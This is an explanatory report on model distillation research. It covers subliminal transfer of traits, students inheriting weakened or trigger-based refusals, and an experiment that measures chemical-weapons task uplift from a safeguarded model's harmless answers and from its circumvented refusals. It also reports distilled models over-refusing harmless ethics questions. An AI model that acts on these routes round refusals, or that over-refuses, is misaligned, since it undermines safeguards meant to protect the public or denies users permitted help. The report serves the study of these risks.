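*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small models whose starting weights and pretraining data could be compared. A run passed only if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students had been trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they were Pythia models that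 differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different architecture, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. These medians cover only the runs that passed, so the typical effect between different models was smaller.

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting model, but sharing one makes a large difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent when both derive from the same model. More data can partly make up for a mismatch. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen teacher told to call itself GPT produced number-only data for a Gemma student. After training on 100,000 examples,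 the student ranked GPT first among its possible identities.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of this add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on context. One student's rate of naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the test used the same introductory instructions as training, but only to about 13% when the test had none. Subliminal learning clearly exists, but it seems too erratic to rely on.

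It should also be weak for outsiders' students of closed models, which almost always start from different weights than their teachers.

### Dispositions and technical knowledge

A preference for cats requires no new knowledge, because the student already has information about cats. Training only has to make one familiar answer more likely, which seems to take very little information. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, and 40–92% of the effect survived in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Nief and colleagues found that when the add-on was fairly small, a single direction of change in the weights could produce most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly explains the effect as the transfer of a steering vector, a fixed addition to a model's internal activations.

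One push of this kind can change what a model tends to say, but it is hard to see how it could teach the student the many separate details of an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. Experiments on animal preferences, though good evidence about dispositions, are therefore very poor evidence about technical knowledge.

Two experiments complicate this a little, because training on number sequences improved students' performance on tests. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on school mathematics problems and had it generate numbers. Students trained on these numbers did better at school mathematics and on a harder mathematics test, while control data in the same format had much less effect.

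*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with science questions. One small student model's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after it trained on numbers from a teacher trained to answer such questions. Numbers from a teacher without that training lowered the score to 47.4%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the choice of teacher made a difference of only 1.5 points, and the ARC-Challenge scores of students from the Gemma family hardly changed.

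Elicitation is the most plausible explanation, since a list of numbers can hardly teach a student science. These results are a reason not to assume that only tastes and attitudes can pass from teacher to student this way, but they don't show a student acquiring a body of facts that it lacked.

### Whether refusals pass to students

Refusing is a disposition as well, so a student might inherit either its teacher's refusals or a weakness in them. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested the inheritance of weakness. They artificially weakened a teacher's refusals to five different degrees and collected its answers to harmless prompts. They used these answers to train students that started from the same model as the teacher. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.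 They then gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated what share of the teacher's change had reached the student:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

The strongest alteration raised the Qwen2.5 teacher's rate of unsafe responses from 4% to 92% of requests. Its student's rate was 60%, against 6% for the control. The student's excess over the control was therefore 0.61 times the teacher's increase. For Llama-2, this ratio never reliably exceeded 0.32, and the student's rate stayed at 5% or below until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. König and colleagues did not test a random alteration of the same strength, so general disruption of the teacher may account for some of the effect.

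Mansurov and colleagues studied hidden rather than weakened refusals. They trained teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger, and the teachers did so at least 99% of the time. They then trained students on the teachers' responses to ordinary prompts. Students that received only text refused about 1% of triggered prompts, almost the same as before training. Students that received the teachers' full probabilities refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%.

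Ordinary refusals are also conditional on the request being dangerous, so a student trained only on harmless exchanges would probably not learn to refuse. It may even lose refusals it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more willing to comply with harmful requests. König's control students hardly changed, perhaps because they were learning from a copy of themselves.

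Finished models show a similar pattern. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched models that had not had the extra training. The original models withstood 80% of adversarial harmful requests, compared with 20% for the distilled versions. In a separate group, which developers had fine-tuned on written reasoning, refusals of harmless ethics questions rose from 0.5% to 83%. Reasoning training can evidently make a model refuse too little or too much.

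Including refusals in the training data does not reliably make a student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 adversarial requests in ten languages. On a separate set of harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. About a third of the teacher's responses carefully discussed something close to a dangerous subject instead of plainly refusing. Removing these responses reduced the loss of safety, and two of the students ended up safer than they were before training. A small student may copy the teacher's readiness to discuss a sensitive subject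 without copying its judgement about where to stop.

Other safety-related behaviour can change while refusals stay the same. *Imprinting* (2026) found that training a student on a teacher's correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions could change how the student later chose between operational goals and human welfare, and that the direction of the change depended on the teacher. Dong and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that had been instructed to be evil. With 40,000 examples, human judges rated 38.0% of the student's responses to open-ended questions as unsafe, compared with 3.3% for the control. The student's tendency to begin its responses to openly harmful requests with a refusal barely changed.

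All of this concerns willingness rather than capability.

No experiment in the table below matches the typical case, in which a closed model withholds technical knowledge and its student starts from different pretrained weights and sees only the teacher's text. The teacher's silence most clearly kept knowledge out when the student had no prior knowledge, and most clearly failed to do so when the student was trained on the teacher's full output probabilities or started from the same model as the teacher.

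| Study | Student's starting point | Form of the data | What the data left out or hid | Did it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | New network | Full probabilities | The digit 3 | Yes, 98.6% recognised after a correction |
| Lee and colleagues | Random weights | Full probabilities | Korean, or multiplication and division | Largely not |
| Lee and colleagues | Model that already had the capability | Full probabilities | The same subjects | Hidden at first, but quickly relearned |
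| Tang and colleagues | Same Pythia model as the teacher | Numbers as text | A favourite animal | Yes, in 97% of runs |
| Tang and colleagues | Different architecture | Numbers as text | A favourite animal | Weakly, in 14% of runs |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Same model or a smaller relative | Ordinary answers as text | A triggered refusal | Hardly at all |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Same model or a smaller relative | Full probabilities on ordinary prompts | A triggered refusal | Yes, 57.5% on average |
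| König and colleagues | Same model as the teacher | Harmless answers as text | Weakened refusals | Partly, with a ratio of up to 0.61 |

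## An experiment in chemistry with harmless answers from a safeguarded model

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained student models on about 5,000 harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their experiment is much closer to the typical case than any test with digits, languages or favourite animals, because the students and their teacher came from different developers, and the students had already trained on a great deal of public text and received only the teacher's written answers. The paper appeared in January 2026 and was presented at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Four of the six researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they were publishing a weakness in their own employer's defences, though the finding also strengthens the company's case against letting others train on its answers.

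### The design

The four students were the open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, where the last number is the size in billions of weights. All the models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The researchers used versions of the students whose refusals other people had already removed. These versions would answer dangerous questions before the experiment, so a rise in their scores reflects greater capability rather than greater willingness to answer.

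However, removing refusals can damage a model, and training on good answers might only repair that damage. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked this on 20 harmless synthesis tasks based on articles in a chemistry journal. On a scale from 0 to 8, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.87, the version without refusals 0.81, and the trained student 1.41. Training raised the average by 0.60, about ten times the 0.06 lost by removing refusals.

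The training answers explained how to make ordinary organic compounds. To keep out anything directly useful for weapons, the researchers had a model rate each compound's potential for misuse and dropped any rated above low. A real adversary would have no reason to be so strict. Because of this screening, a more accurate filter for harmful content would not have stopped the collection. The researchers also didn't use decomposition, since their questions had little in common with the weapons tasks beyond chemistry.

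After training, each student wrote answers to eight tasks that Sharma and colleagues had devised for a 2025 study of Anthropic's output classifiers. The tasks cover making, purifying and handling dangerous agents and producing them on a larger scale, as well as more general skills such as laboratory safety and checking a product's purity. One of the eight is mainly about a biological agent.

Answer length could have distorted the comparison, because longer answers tend to score better. On one task, Claude's answers averaged about 8,000 characters and Llama's about 4,000. Kaunismaa and colleagues estimate that a student model that learned only to match Claude's length might have appeared to close 44% of the gap between them, more than the experiment's main result. They therefore instructed every model to aim for about 6,200 characters and discarded answers more than 1,000 characters off. They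 did this in nearly all of their experiments, but not in the one that varied the amount of training data.

### Performance gap recovered

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, the share of the score gap between a weak and a strong model that training closes. If m is a model's score, W the weak model before training, F the same model after training (the student), and S the strong model, then

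$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 0.8, the strong model 2.6, and the student 1.5. The gap between the weak and strong models is 1.8 points, and training closed 0.7 points of it, so the student recovered 39% of the gap. The figure would be negative if the student got worse and above 100% if it overtook the strong model.

Kaunismaa and colleagues calculate this for each task and average the results, weighting every task equally. They leave out any task on which the strong model did not clearly outscore the weak one, because dividing by a tiny gap would produce extreme percentages. The strong model in nearly every calculation is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals circumvented.

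Recovering 39% of the gap does not mean that a student has a 39% chance of producing a working procedure, and the measure doesn't show whether the strong model's own procedures would work. The score also averages over the parts of a task, so a student could improve on most parts and still fail nearly every time, as in the ten-step example.

The percentage also depends on which strong model is used to measure the gap. If a newer teacher writes the training answers but the gap is still measured up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a student with a high percentage may still be well below its own teacher. With the invented scores above, a student that recovered 71% of the gap would score about 2.1. If its teacher scored 4.0, the student would have recovered only 40% of the distance to that teacher.

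### Two ways of scoring an answer

The results depend on how the answers were scored, and the researchers used two methods. The first was a rubric that Sharma and colleagues had used earlier. They generated many answers with a version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet that did not refuse, noted technical details that came up often, such as temperatures and reagents, and counted how many of these details a new answer contained. This method is cheap to run and consistent, but it does not separately penalize mistakes.

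Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced it with what they call an anchored comparison. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the answer with several reference answers, the anchors, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. It compares three or four parts of the task separately on accuracy, detail and the order of the steps. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be correct, because they are only a fixed point of comparison.

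To test whether either method tracks real quality, the researchers paid chemical weapons experts to compare 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks, including answers from a trained student, and judge which answer in each pair would help a novice more. The anchored comparison agreed with the experts on 88% of pairs. The rubric agreed on 75%, only slightly more than the 72% that always choosing the longer answer would have achieved. The rubric was worse than length at reflecting how strongly the experts preferred one answer. The rank correlation with their ratings, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is none, was 0.54 for the anchored comparison, 0.43 for length and 0.32 for the rubric.

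In another check, GPT-4.1 planted realistic technical mistakes in good answers. The anchored comparison caught 50.9% of them and lowered the score as a result, while the rubric caught 10.5%. No other judge model the researchers tried caught more than 34.3%.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also scored expert-checked procedures from the chemistry journal as if a model had written them. These averaged 4.6 on the anchored comparison, against 2.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Llama. On the rubric, the published procedures scored about 40%, the same as Llama, while Claude scored 82%. They acknowledge that this result probably exaggerates the rubric's faults, because the journal's procedures are research-level chemistry, where the model answers the rubric was based on were more likely to be wrong.

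The anchored comparison is clearly the better method, but its judge missed half of the planted mistakes, including more than a quarter of the most obvious ones. That is weak performance in a field where one mistake can ruin the product. A student probably makes subtle errors more often than its teacher, and missing them would make the student look closer to the teacher than it is. The experts found the judge impressive overall, but they noticed that it occasionally made numerical errors and tended to give the benefit of the doubt to whichever answer it had already rated higher.

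The judge also became less consistent when two answers were close in quality. When it repeatedly compared Llama's answers with Claude's, 76.0% of its points agreed across repetitions, but this fell to 59.9% when both answers came from Claude. Averaging over many judgements reduces this noise, but results are still less reliable for students that come close to Claude than for students far below it.

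Nobody carried out any of the procedures in a laboratory. In the expert trial, the scores mostly agreed with chemists' judgments of the written procedures, which is useful but is not evidence that a student model's procedure would work.

### What the students gained

All four students improved after training on Claude's harmless answers. The table gives the average share of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that each student recovered on the anchored comparison, along with two baselines.

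| Student | Trained on Claude's harmless answers | Trained on its own answers | Trained on textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 0.8% | −2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.3% | 3.0% | −7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 35.2% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8% | −1.1% | −4.6% |

The larger students recovered more, though this doesn't show that they learned more. The calculation measures each student against its own starting point, so a small student that starts lower has a wider gap to close. It could gain as many points as a large one and still recover a lower percentage.

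In the baseline that tests whether the training procedure is enough by itself, the student trained on questions and answers it had written. It gained almost nothing, so the improvement comes from something in Claude's answers rather than from practice at writing chemistry procedures.

For the textbook baseline, the researchers trained the students on about 14 million tokens of free chemistry textbooks, from secondary school to undergraduate level, which was more than the 9.7 million tokens of Claude's answers. None of the students improved noticeably. The format may have been the reason, since textbooks are continuous prose and the tasks ask for answers to questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this by turning the textbook sections into questions and answers and training Llama 3.3 70B again. It recovered −1.7% of the gap (standard error 2.7), effectively no change.

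The researchers conclude that public data is not enough and that this kind of improvement may be possible only with the strongest models, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. An undergraduate textbook explains why reactions happen but seldom takes a reader through a complete laboratory procedure, so even in question form it teaches something different from what the tasks require. Published procedures would have made a harder comparison, and the researchers had collected roughly 2,000 of them to test their scoring methods.

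It is not clear that the teacher had to be a closed model. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, scored 3.9 on the harmless synthesis tasks, compared with Claude's 2.6. These scores should be treated with some caution because both models had helped to write the anchors, but DeepSeek-R1's harmless answers might have trained a student at least as well. The experiment shows that a safeguarded teacher's permitted answers can improve a weaker student, but not that the student needed a safeguarded teacher to get this improvement.

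Claude's answers also beat both baselines on the rubric, but the results were less consistent. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap and the other three models between 34% and 36%, while the baselines ranged from −34.2% to 18.0%. Llama's high score may partly reflect vocabulary. The rubric's terms came from a model closely related to the teacher, so a student that picked up Claude's usual wording for a procedure would score points whether or not the procedure was sound.

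The experiment used only eight tasks, and the results varied considerably between them. Improvement tended to be smallest on tasks about making an agent, which are arguably the most important. The standard errors measure only how much a student's answers to the same tasks vary, so they don't show how the students would do on eight different tasks.

### A stronger teacher and more data

The researchers then changed the teacher but kept the same student, Llama 3.3 70B, and the same list of compounds. The student improved further with each newer model in the Anthropic and OpenAI families. Claude 4 Opus appeared less than a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its answers raised the recovered gap from 38.8% to 71.1%, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one task, the student recovered about 180% of the gap, which put it well ahead of the older Claude.

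So the older teacher, not the student, had limited the first result. Llama 3.3 70B could do much better on these tasks than training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers had revealed. An open-weight model that looks safe at release may therefore become more capable later, when someone trains it on answers from a teacher that did not exist at the time.

More data also helped, but the student stopped improving at around 500 answers on some tasks and was still improving at 10,000 on others. Unlike the other tests, this experiment did not control for length, so the sizes of the gains are less certain.

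The researchers added a classifier to screen the teacher's outputs, and it blocked answers to nearly all ordinary chemistry questions. Even so, a student trained on harmless answers that the classifier allowed gained about as much as one trained on harmless answers from a model without the classifier.

### Distance between the fields

If the teacher's answers only taught the student to write in a more polished and detailed way, their subject should hardly matter. To test this, Kaunismaa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless answers in a similar style in six subject areas, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set separately.

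| Subject of the harmless answers | Gap recovered on the weapons tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry, making compounds | 33.7% | 3.6 |
| Organic chemistry, other topics | 28.6% | 4.9 |
| General science and engineering | 17.7% | 3.5 |
| Biology | 16.9% | 4.1 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% | 3.5 |
| Inorganic chemistry, making compounds | 7.4% | 3.4 |

Most chemical weapons are organic (carbon-based) compounds, so the top two rows are closest to the tasks. The subject of the answers clearly matters. Answers about making inorganic compounds recovered less than a quarter as much of the gap as answers about making organic ones, even though both have much the same form, with quantities, conditions and numbered steps. Style may account for a few points of the improvement, but it can hardly account for most of it.

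The order of the lower rows seems odd, since biology is further from organic chemistry than inorganic chemistry is. The paper's appendix explains that biology answers helped most on the one task that was really about a biological agent, which inflates their average. It also suggests that general science may teach methods for checking a product's purity, which several of the tasks require. When the researchers examined three tasks part by part, the student trained on general science had improved most on the purity checks in one task, second most in another and only weakly in the third. The purity explanation is therefore plausible but not well supported.

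In the paper, Kaunismaa and colleagues treat the drop-off as fairly good news for developers, because they might only have to restrict a limited set of harmless subjects. In their conference slides, they are more cautious, describing the gain from other fields as only "somewhat less". The restricted subjects would also have to include most of organic chemistry, on which the pharmaceutical and plastics industries depend. Nobody has tested whether a stronger teacher would make answers from a more distant field more useful.

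### How much the refusals took away

So far, the comparisons show that harmless answers help. To find out what refusal itself achieves, one has to compare the student with another student whose teacher did not refuse. Kaunismaa and colleagues produced such a teacher by circumventing the refusals of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected answers about chemical weapons by the same general method that they had used for the six harmless subjects. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 50.9% of the gap after training on the harmful answers and 33.7% after training on harmless answers about making organic compounds. (The figure of 50.9% has nothing to do with the identical share of planted mistakes.)

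The difference is 17.2 percentage points, or about a third of the improvement from the harmful answers. This is the closest the literature comes to directly measuring how much refusals limit what a student model learns. It suggests that refusals reduce the improvement, but that the student still gets about two-thirds of it.

The comparison uses 33.7% rather than the better-known 38.8% because the 38.8% came from an earlier collection that the researchers built differently. Comparing 38.8% with 50.9% would mix the effect of refusals with the effect of how the collection was built. The fraction is also imprecise, because a change of one standard error in either direction in the harmless result would put the reduction between 27% and 41%, without counting any error in the harmful result.

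A more important reservation is that the harmful answers did not cover the substances in the eight tasks. The researchers removed every question and answer that mentioned one of them, to avoid training the student on the test itself, so the student learned about some chemical weapons and was tested on others. A teacher without safeguards would explain the substance the user asked about, including specific facts that can't be learned from other substances. Refusals should work best on such facts, so the experiment probably understates what refusals keep from a student, perhaps by a lot.

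Circumventing the refusals may also have changed the quality of Claude's answers. If it made them worse, the harmful collection would be poorer than a truly unguarded teacher's, and refusals would again look less effective than they are. But on the 20 harmless tasks, Claude scored 2.85 with the circumvention and 2.75 without it. The researchers infer that the method may have slightly improved the harmful answers too, in which case the experiment would overstate the effect of refusals. They had no unguarded version of Claude to check this on the weapons tasks, but an improvement of a tenth of a point could not make up for the missing substances.

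Someone with an unguarded teacher would have little need to train a student, because they could ask the teacher directly and get its full ability. Refusals that hold take away that direct help. The experiment measures the more limited protection that remains when an adversary trains a student on permitted answers instead, and it provides little evidence about how useful refusals are against people who don't train models.

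Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that the strength of the teacher matters more than its refusals, since harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus (71.1%) helped the student more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9%). This is persuasive as a point about timing, because less than a year of progress more than made up for whatever the older model's refusals kept from the student. But the comparison changes both the teacher and the type of answer. The researchers did not report training a student on harmful answers from Claude 4 Opus, and such a student might have done even better. The stronger teacher's refusals could therefore be withholding as large a share of what it could teach as the older model's did.

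### New chemistry or better elicitation

The student's improvement could come from new learning, elicitation or both. Kaunismaa and colleagues looked for new facts by examining synthesis routes, the sequences of reactions that lead to a product. For four of the tasks, they sampled 40 answers from Llama 3.3 70B before training and 40 afterwards, and had a model check how many contained a valid route.

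| Task | Valid route before training | Valid route after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 11% |
| C | 100% | 100% |
| D | 16% | 17% |

They call the result for task B concerning because the student gave a route that it had never given before, although its training data contained only harmless chemistry. This is the experiment's best evidence that a withheld fact can reach a student, but it is weak. An 11% rate in 40 answers is four or five answers. The difference could be luck, since a model that gave the route in one answer in 20 before training would quite often give none in a sample of 40. The loss on task A is much harder to explain by chance. Averaged over the four tasks, the share of valid routes fell slightly, from about 35% to 32%.

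The student's answers improved overall but its knowledge of routes did not, which suggests that it mainly gained skill. In another test that supports this, the researchers gave the model a correct route and compared its answers before and after training. The trained student generally used the route at least as well as the untrained model, and much better on two tasks. On a task where the model already knew the route, the hint lowered its score, perhaps because the student then left out explanations that the task had asked for. Overall, the results fit the idea that a student can get its skill from the teacher and its facts from somewhere else. An adversary who already has the facts could therefore gain more from the teacher's harmless answers than the headline figure suggests.

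On the harmless synthesis tasks, the student's score rose from 0.81 to 1.41, while Claude scored 2.75. The student therefore recovered about 31% of the gap, not far below the 38.8% it recovered on the weapons tasks. Training on the answers seems to have improved its chemistry in general, including its performance on the weapons tasks.

It is harder to say how much of this skill the model already had. When the researchers put a few of Claude's harmless answers in the prompt instead of training on them, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 15.4% of the gap with three examples and at most 17.5% with any number up to 50. Three examples can teach very little chemistry, so most of that gain must be due to elicitation, or possibly to answer length, which the researchers did not filter for here. Training on thousands of answers recovered more than twice as much. The extra gain could come from new learning or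 from elicitation that a few examples are too weak to achieve, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

For chemistry, the distinction may not matter much in practice, because the student ends up more capable either way, but it matters a great deal for predicting results in other fields. The slides by Kaunismaa and colleagues list as an open question whether the method would work in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology. No other group appears to have published a replication, even in chemistry. An exact one would be difficult without the original team's help, because they withheld the tasks and rubrics for safety.

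## Experiments on the transfer of reasoning skill

The students in the chemistry experiment seemed to gain skill more than facts. Some of that skill may have been specific to organic chemistry, and some may have been general reasoning. A developer could not keep students from learning general reasoning by restricting answers about chemistry, because a teacher's solutions to mathematics and programming problems also display it. Most experiments on how well such skill transfers do not involve weapons, and their results have changed a lot since 2023.

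### Early students copied the style

In early 2023, several groups claimed that cheaply trained imitations of ChatGPT were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations. They used GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. For this part of the work, they trained the models on ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website.

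About 70 crowd workers compared an imitation model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better. But on tests with definite right answers, the imitation models did not improve in general knowledge, factual accuracy or programming, and sometimes got worse, even when the researchers added more data.

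The students had mostly learned presentation. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, while a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student explained a technical method in the same layout as ChatGPT and got it completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise easily missed such errors, and ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends. These results are a good reason to be cautious about any study that scores written answers, including the chemistry experiment, whose judge missed about half of the planted mistakes.

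A second result in the same paper is more relevant to hazardous fields because it concerns narrow data. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT data | After targeted ChatGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
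| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The targeted data closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one, but the broad data made both worse. Six thousand questions could not have covered much of Wikipedia, so most of the gain probably came from LLaMA recalling what it had learned in pretraining and answering in the short form the test requires.

Gudibande and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning in general as a light way of training a model to extract its own knowledge. They add that teaching a model facts it does not already know may train it to guess. A student model trained on a much more knowledgeable teacher's answers could then learn to give confident details without a basis for them, which would be a serious fault in a laboratory procedure.

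They concluded that open models would gain more from better pre-training than from more imitation data. But they had tried only supervised fine-tuning on data gathered by simple methods, and acknowledged that feedback from the teacher or a more careful choice of questions might work better.

### Reasoning traces and stronger students

Much larger gains came in 2025. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and six smaller models trained on its outputs. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning for the smaller models, on about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems.

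The usual test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard competition problems. A student with 32 billion weights, built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5, solved 72.6% of them on average, not far below R1's 79.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not write out long reasoning, solved 9.3%. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it solved only 47.0%. Learning from a stronger model's traces was therefore more effective than the student's own trial and error, at least with that amount of training.

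Muennighoff and colleagues soon showed, in a project called s1, that a student could improve with far less data. They selected 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000 and collected answers and reasoning traces from a version of Google's Gemini, a closed model that still showed its reasoning at the time. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on this data.

| Test | Before training | After training on 1,000 traces |
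|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 59.6% |

On AIME, the number of problems solved rose from 8 to 17. Two of the extra nine came from a technique that makes the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. Without that technique, a model trained on all 59,000 questions solved only one more problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000.

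A thousand worked solutions are hardly enough to teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability was already present after pre-training and that fine-tuning activated it. If so, s1 is mainly a case of elicitation. This explanation is consistent with the 2023 paper, even if the scores appear less so. Gudibande and colleagues had expected progress to come from stronger starting models, and Qwen2.5 was far stronger than LLaMA, having been trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with about one trillion for LLaMA 13B.

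The training data had also changed. The 2023 student models learned from miscellaneous conversations, which rarely show how to work through a hard problem. The 2025 models learned from long solutions to problems chosen for their difficulty, and could also write at length before giving an answer. These changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The gains in mathematics did not extend equally to subjects that need more facts. The smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times GPT-4o's share. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which blind guessing scores 25%, it scored 33.8%, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. The comparison is only suggestive, because this student was built on a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics and a model that small can store relatively few facts. But the results are what one would expect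 if traces transmit ways of working more easily than knowledge.

### How much the teacher contributes

Developers now use this kind of training routinely. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) sets out a common account of what each stage of training contributes. Pre-training teaches language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world, a middle stage adds knowledge of particular fields, and the final stage brings out behaviour such as following instructions or working through a mathematics problem. On this account, a developer who trains a finished open-weight model on a few thousand answers is working at the final stage, and should expect the model to use its existing knowledge better but gain little new knowledge.

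The account is simplified. CNAS points out that distilled data can also enter earlier stages of training. A company with many millions of answers could use them to teach a subject in some depth.

Gains from training on a teacher's outputs can also be wrongly credited to the teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a meaningful improvement in financial reasoning after the software company CTGT trained an open-weight American model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. But a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score, so the more advanced teacher had apparently added nothing that the test could detect.

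In the chemistry experiment, by contrast, students trained on their own answers gained almost nothing. The two results are compatible, because a student may already have enough financial skill to teach itself but not enough skill in chemistry. CTGT offers finance models, so its figures need independent confirmation. Still, they show how the effect of extra training can look like the effect of a particular teacher in a before-and-after comparison.

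Training on another model's outputs can also lower a student's scores without removing its abilities. *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers labelled the training examples as belonging to one of two modes. The student's performance fell only in the mode associated with the other model's outputs. The researchers infer that the student had learned habits tied to that context and kept its general ability. A poor score straight after distillation may therefore understate what a student can do, and a little more training may bring out the abilities it missed.

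### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

The most direct evidence on a hazardous field comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's models help users with programming and defensive security, and the company wanted to know whether a student model trained on that harmless work would learn skills that attackers could also use.

Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users can normally see: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the record of the teacher's tool use. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Both then went through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

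The scores appear in a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's charts, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). It describes the teacher as an "Astra-class" model, after OpenAI's most capable line. The two tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, both measure cyber skills. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs used in web browsers. OpenAI varied how much each student could write while working on a problem, up to about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

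| Test | Stage of training | Token budget | Student trained on visible material | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
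| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces did better on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. At smaller budgets, the order could reverse. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, states that after reinforcement learning this student led only at the maximum budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, as an advantage that persisted at higher budgets. The Spanish report is more specific and fits the scores above, so it seems safest to count only the lead at the maximum budget.

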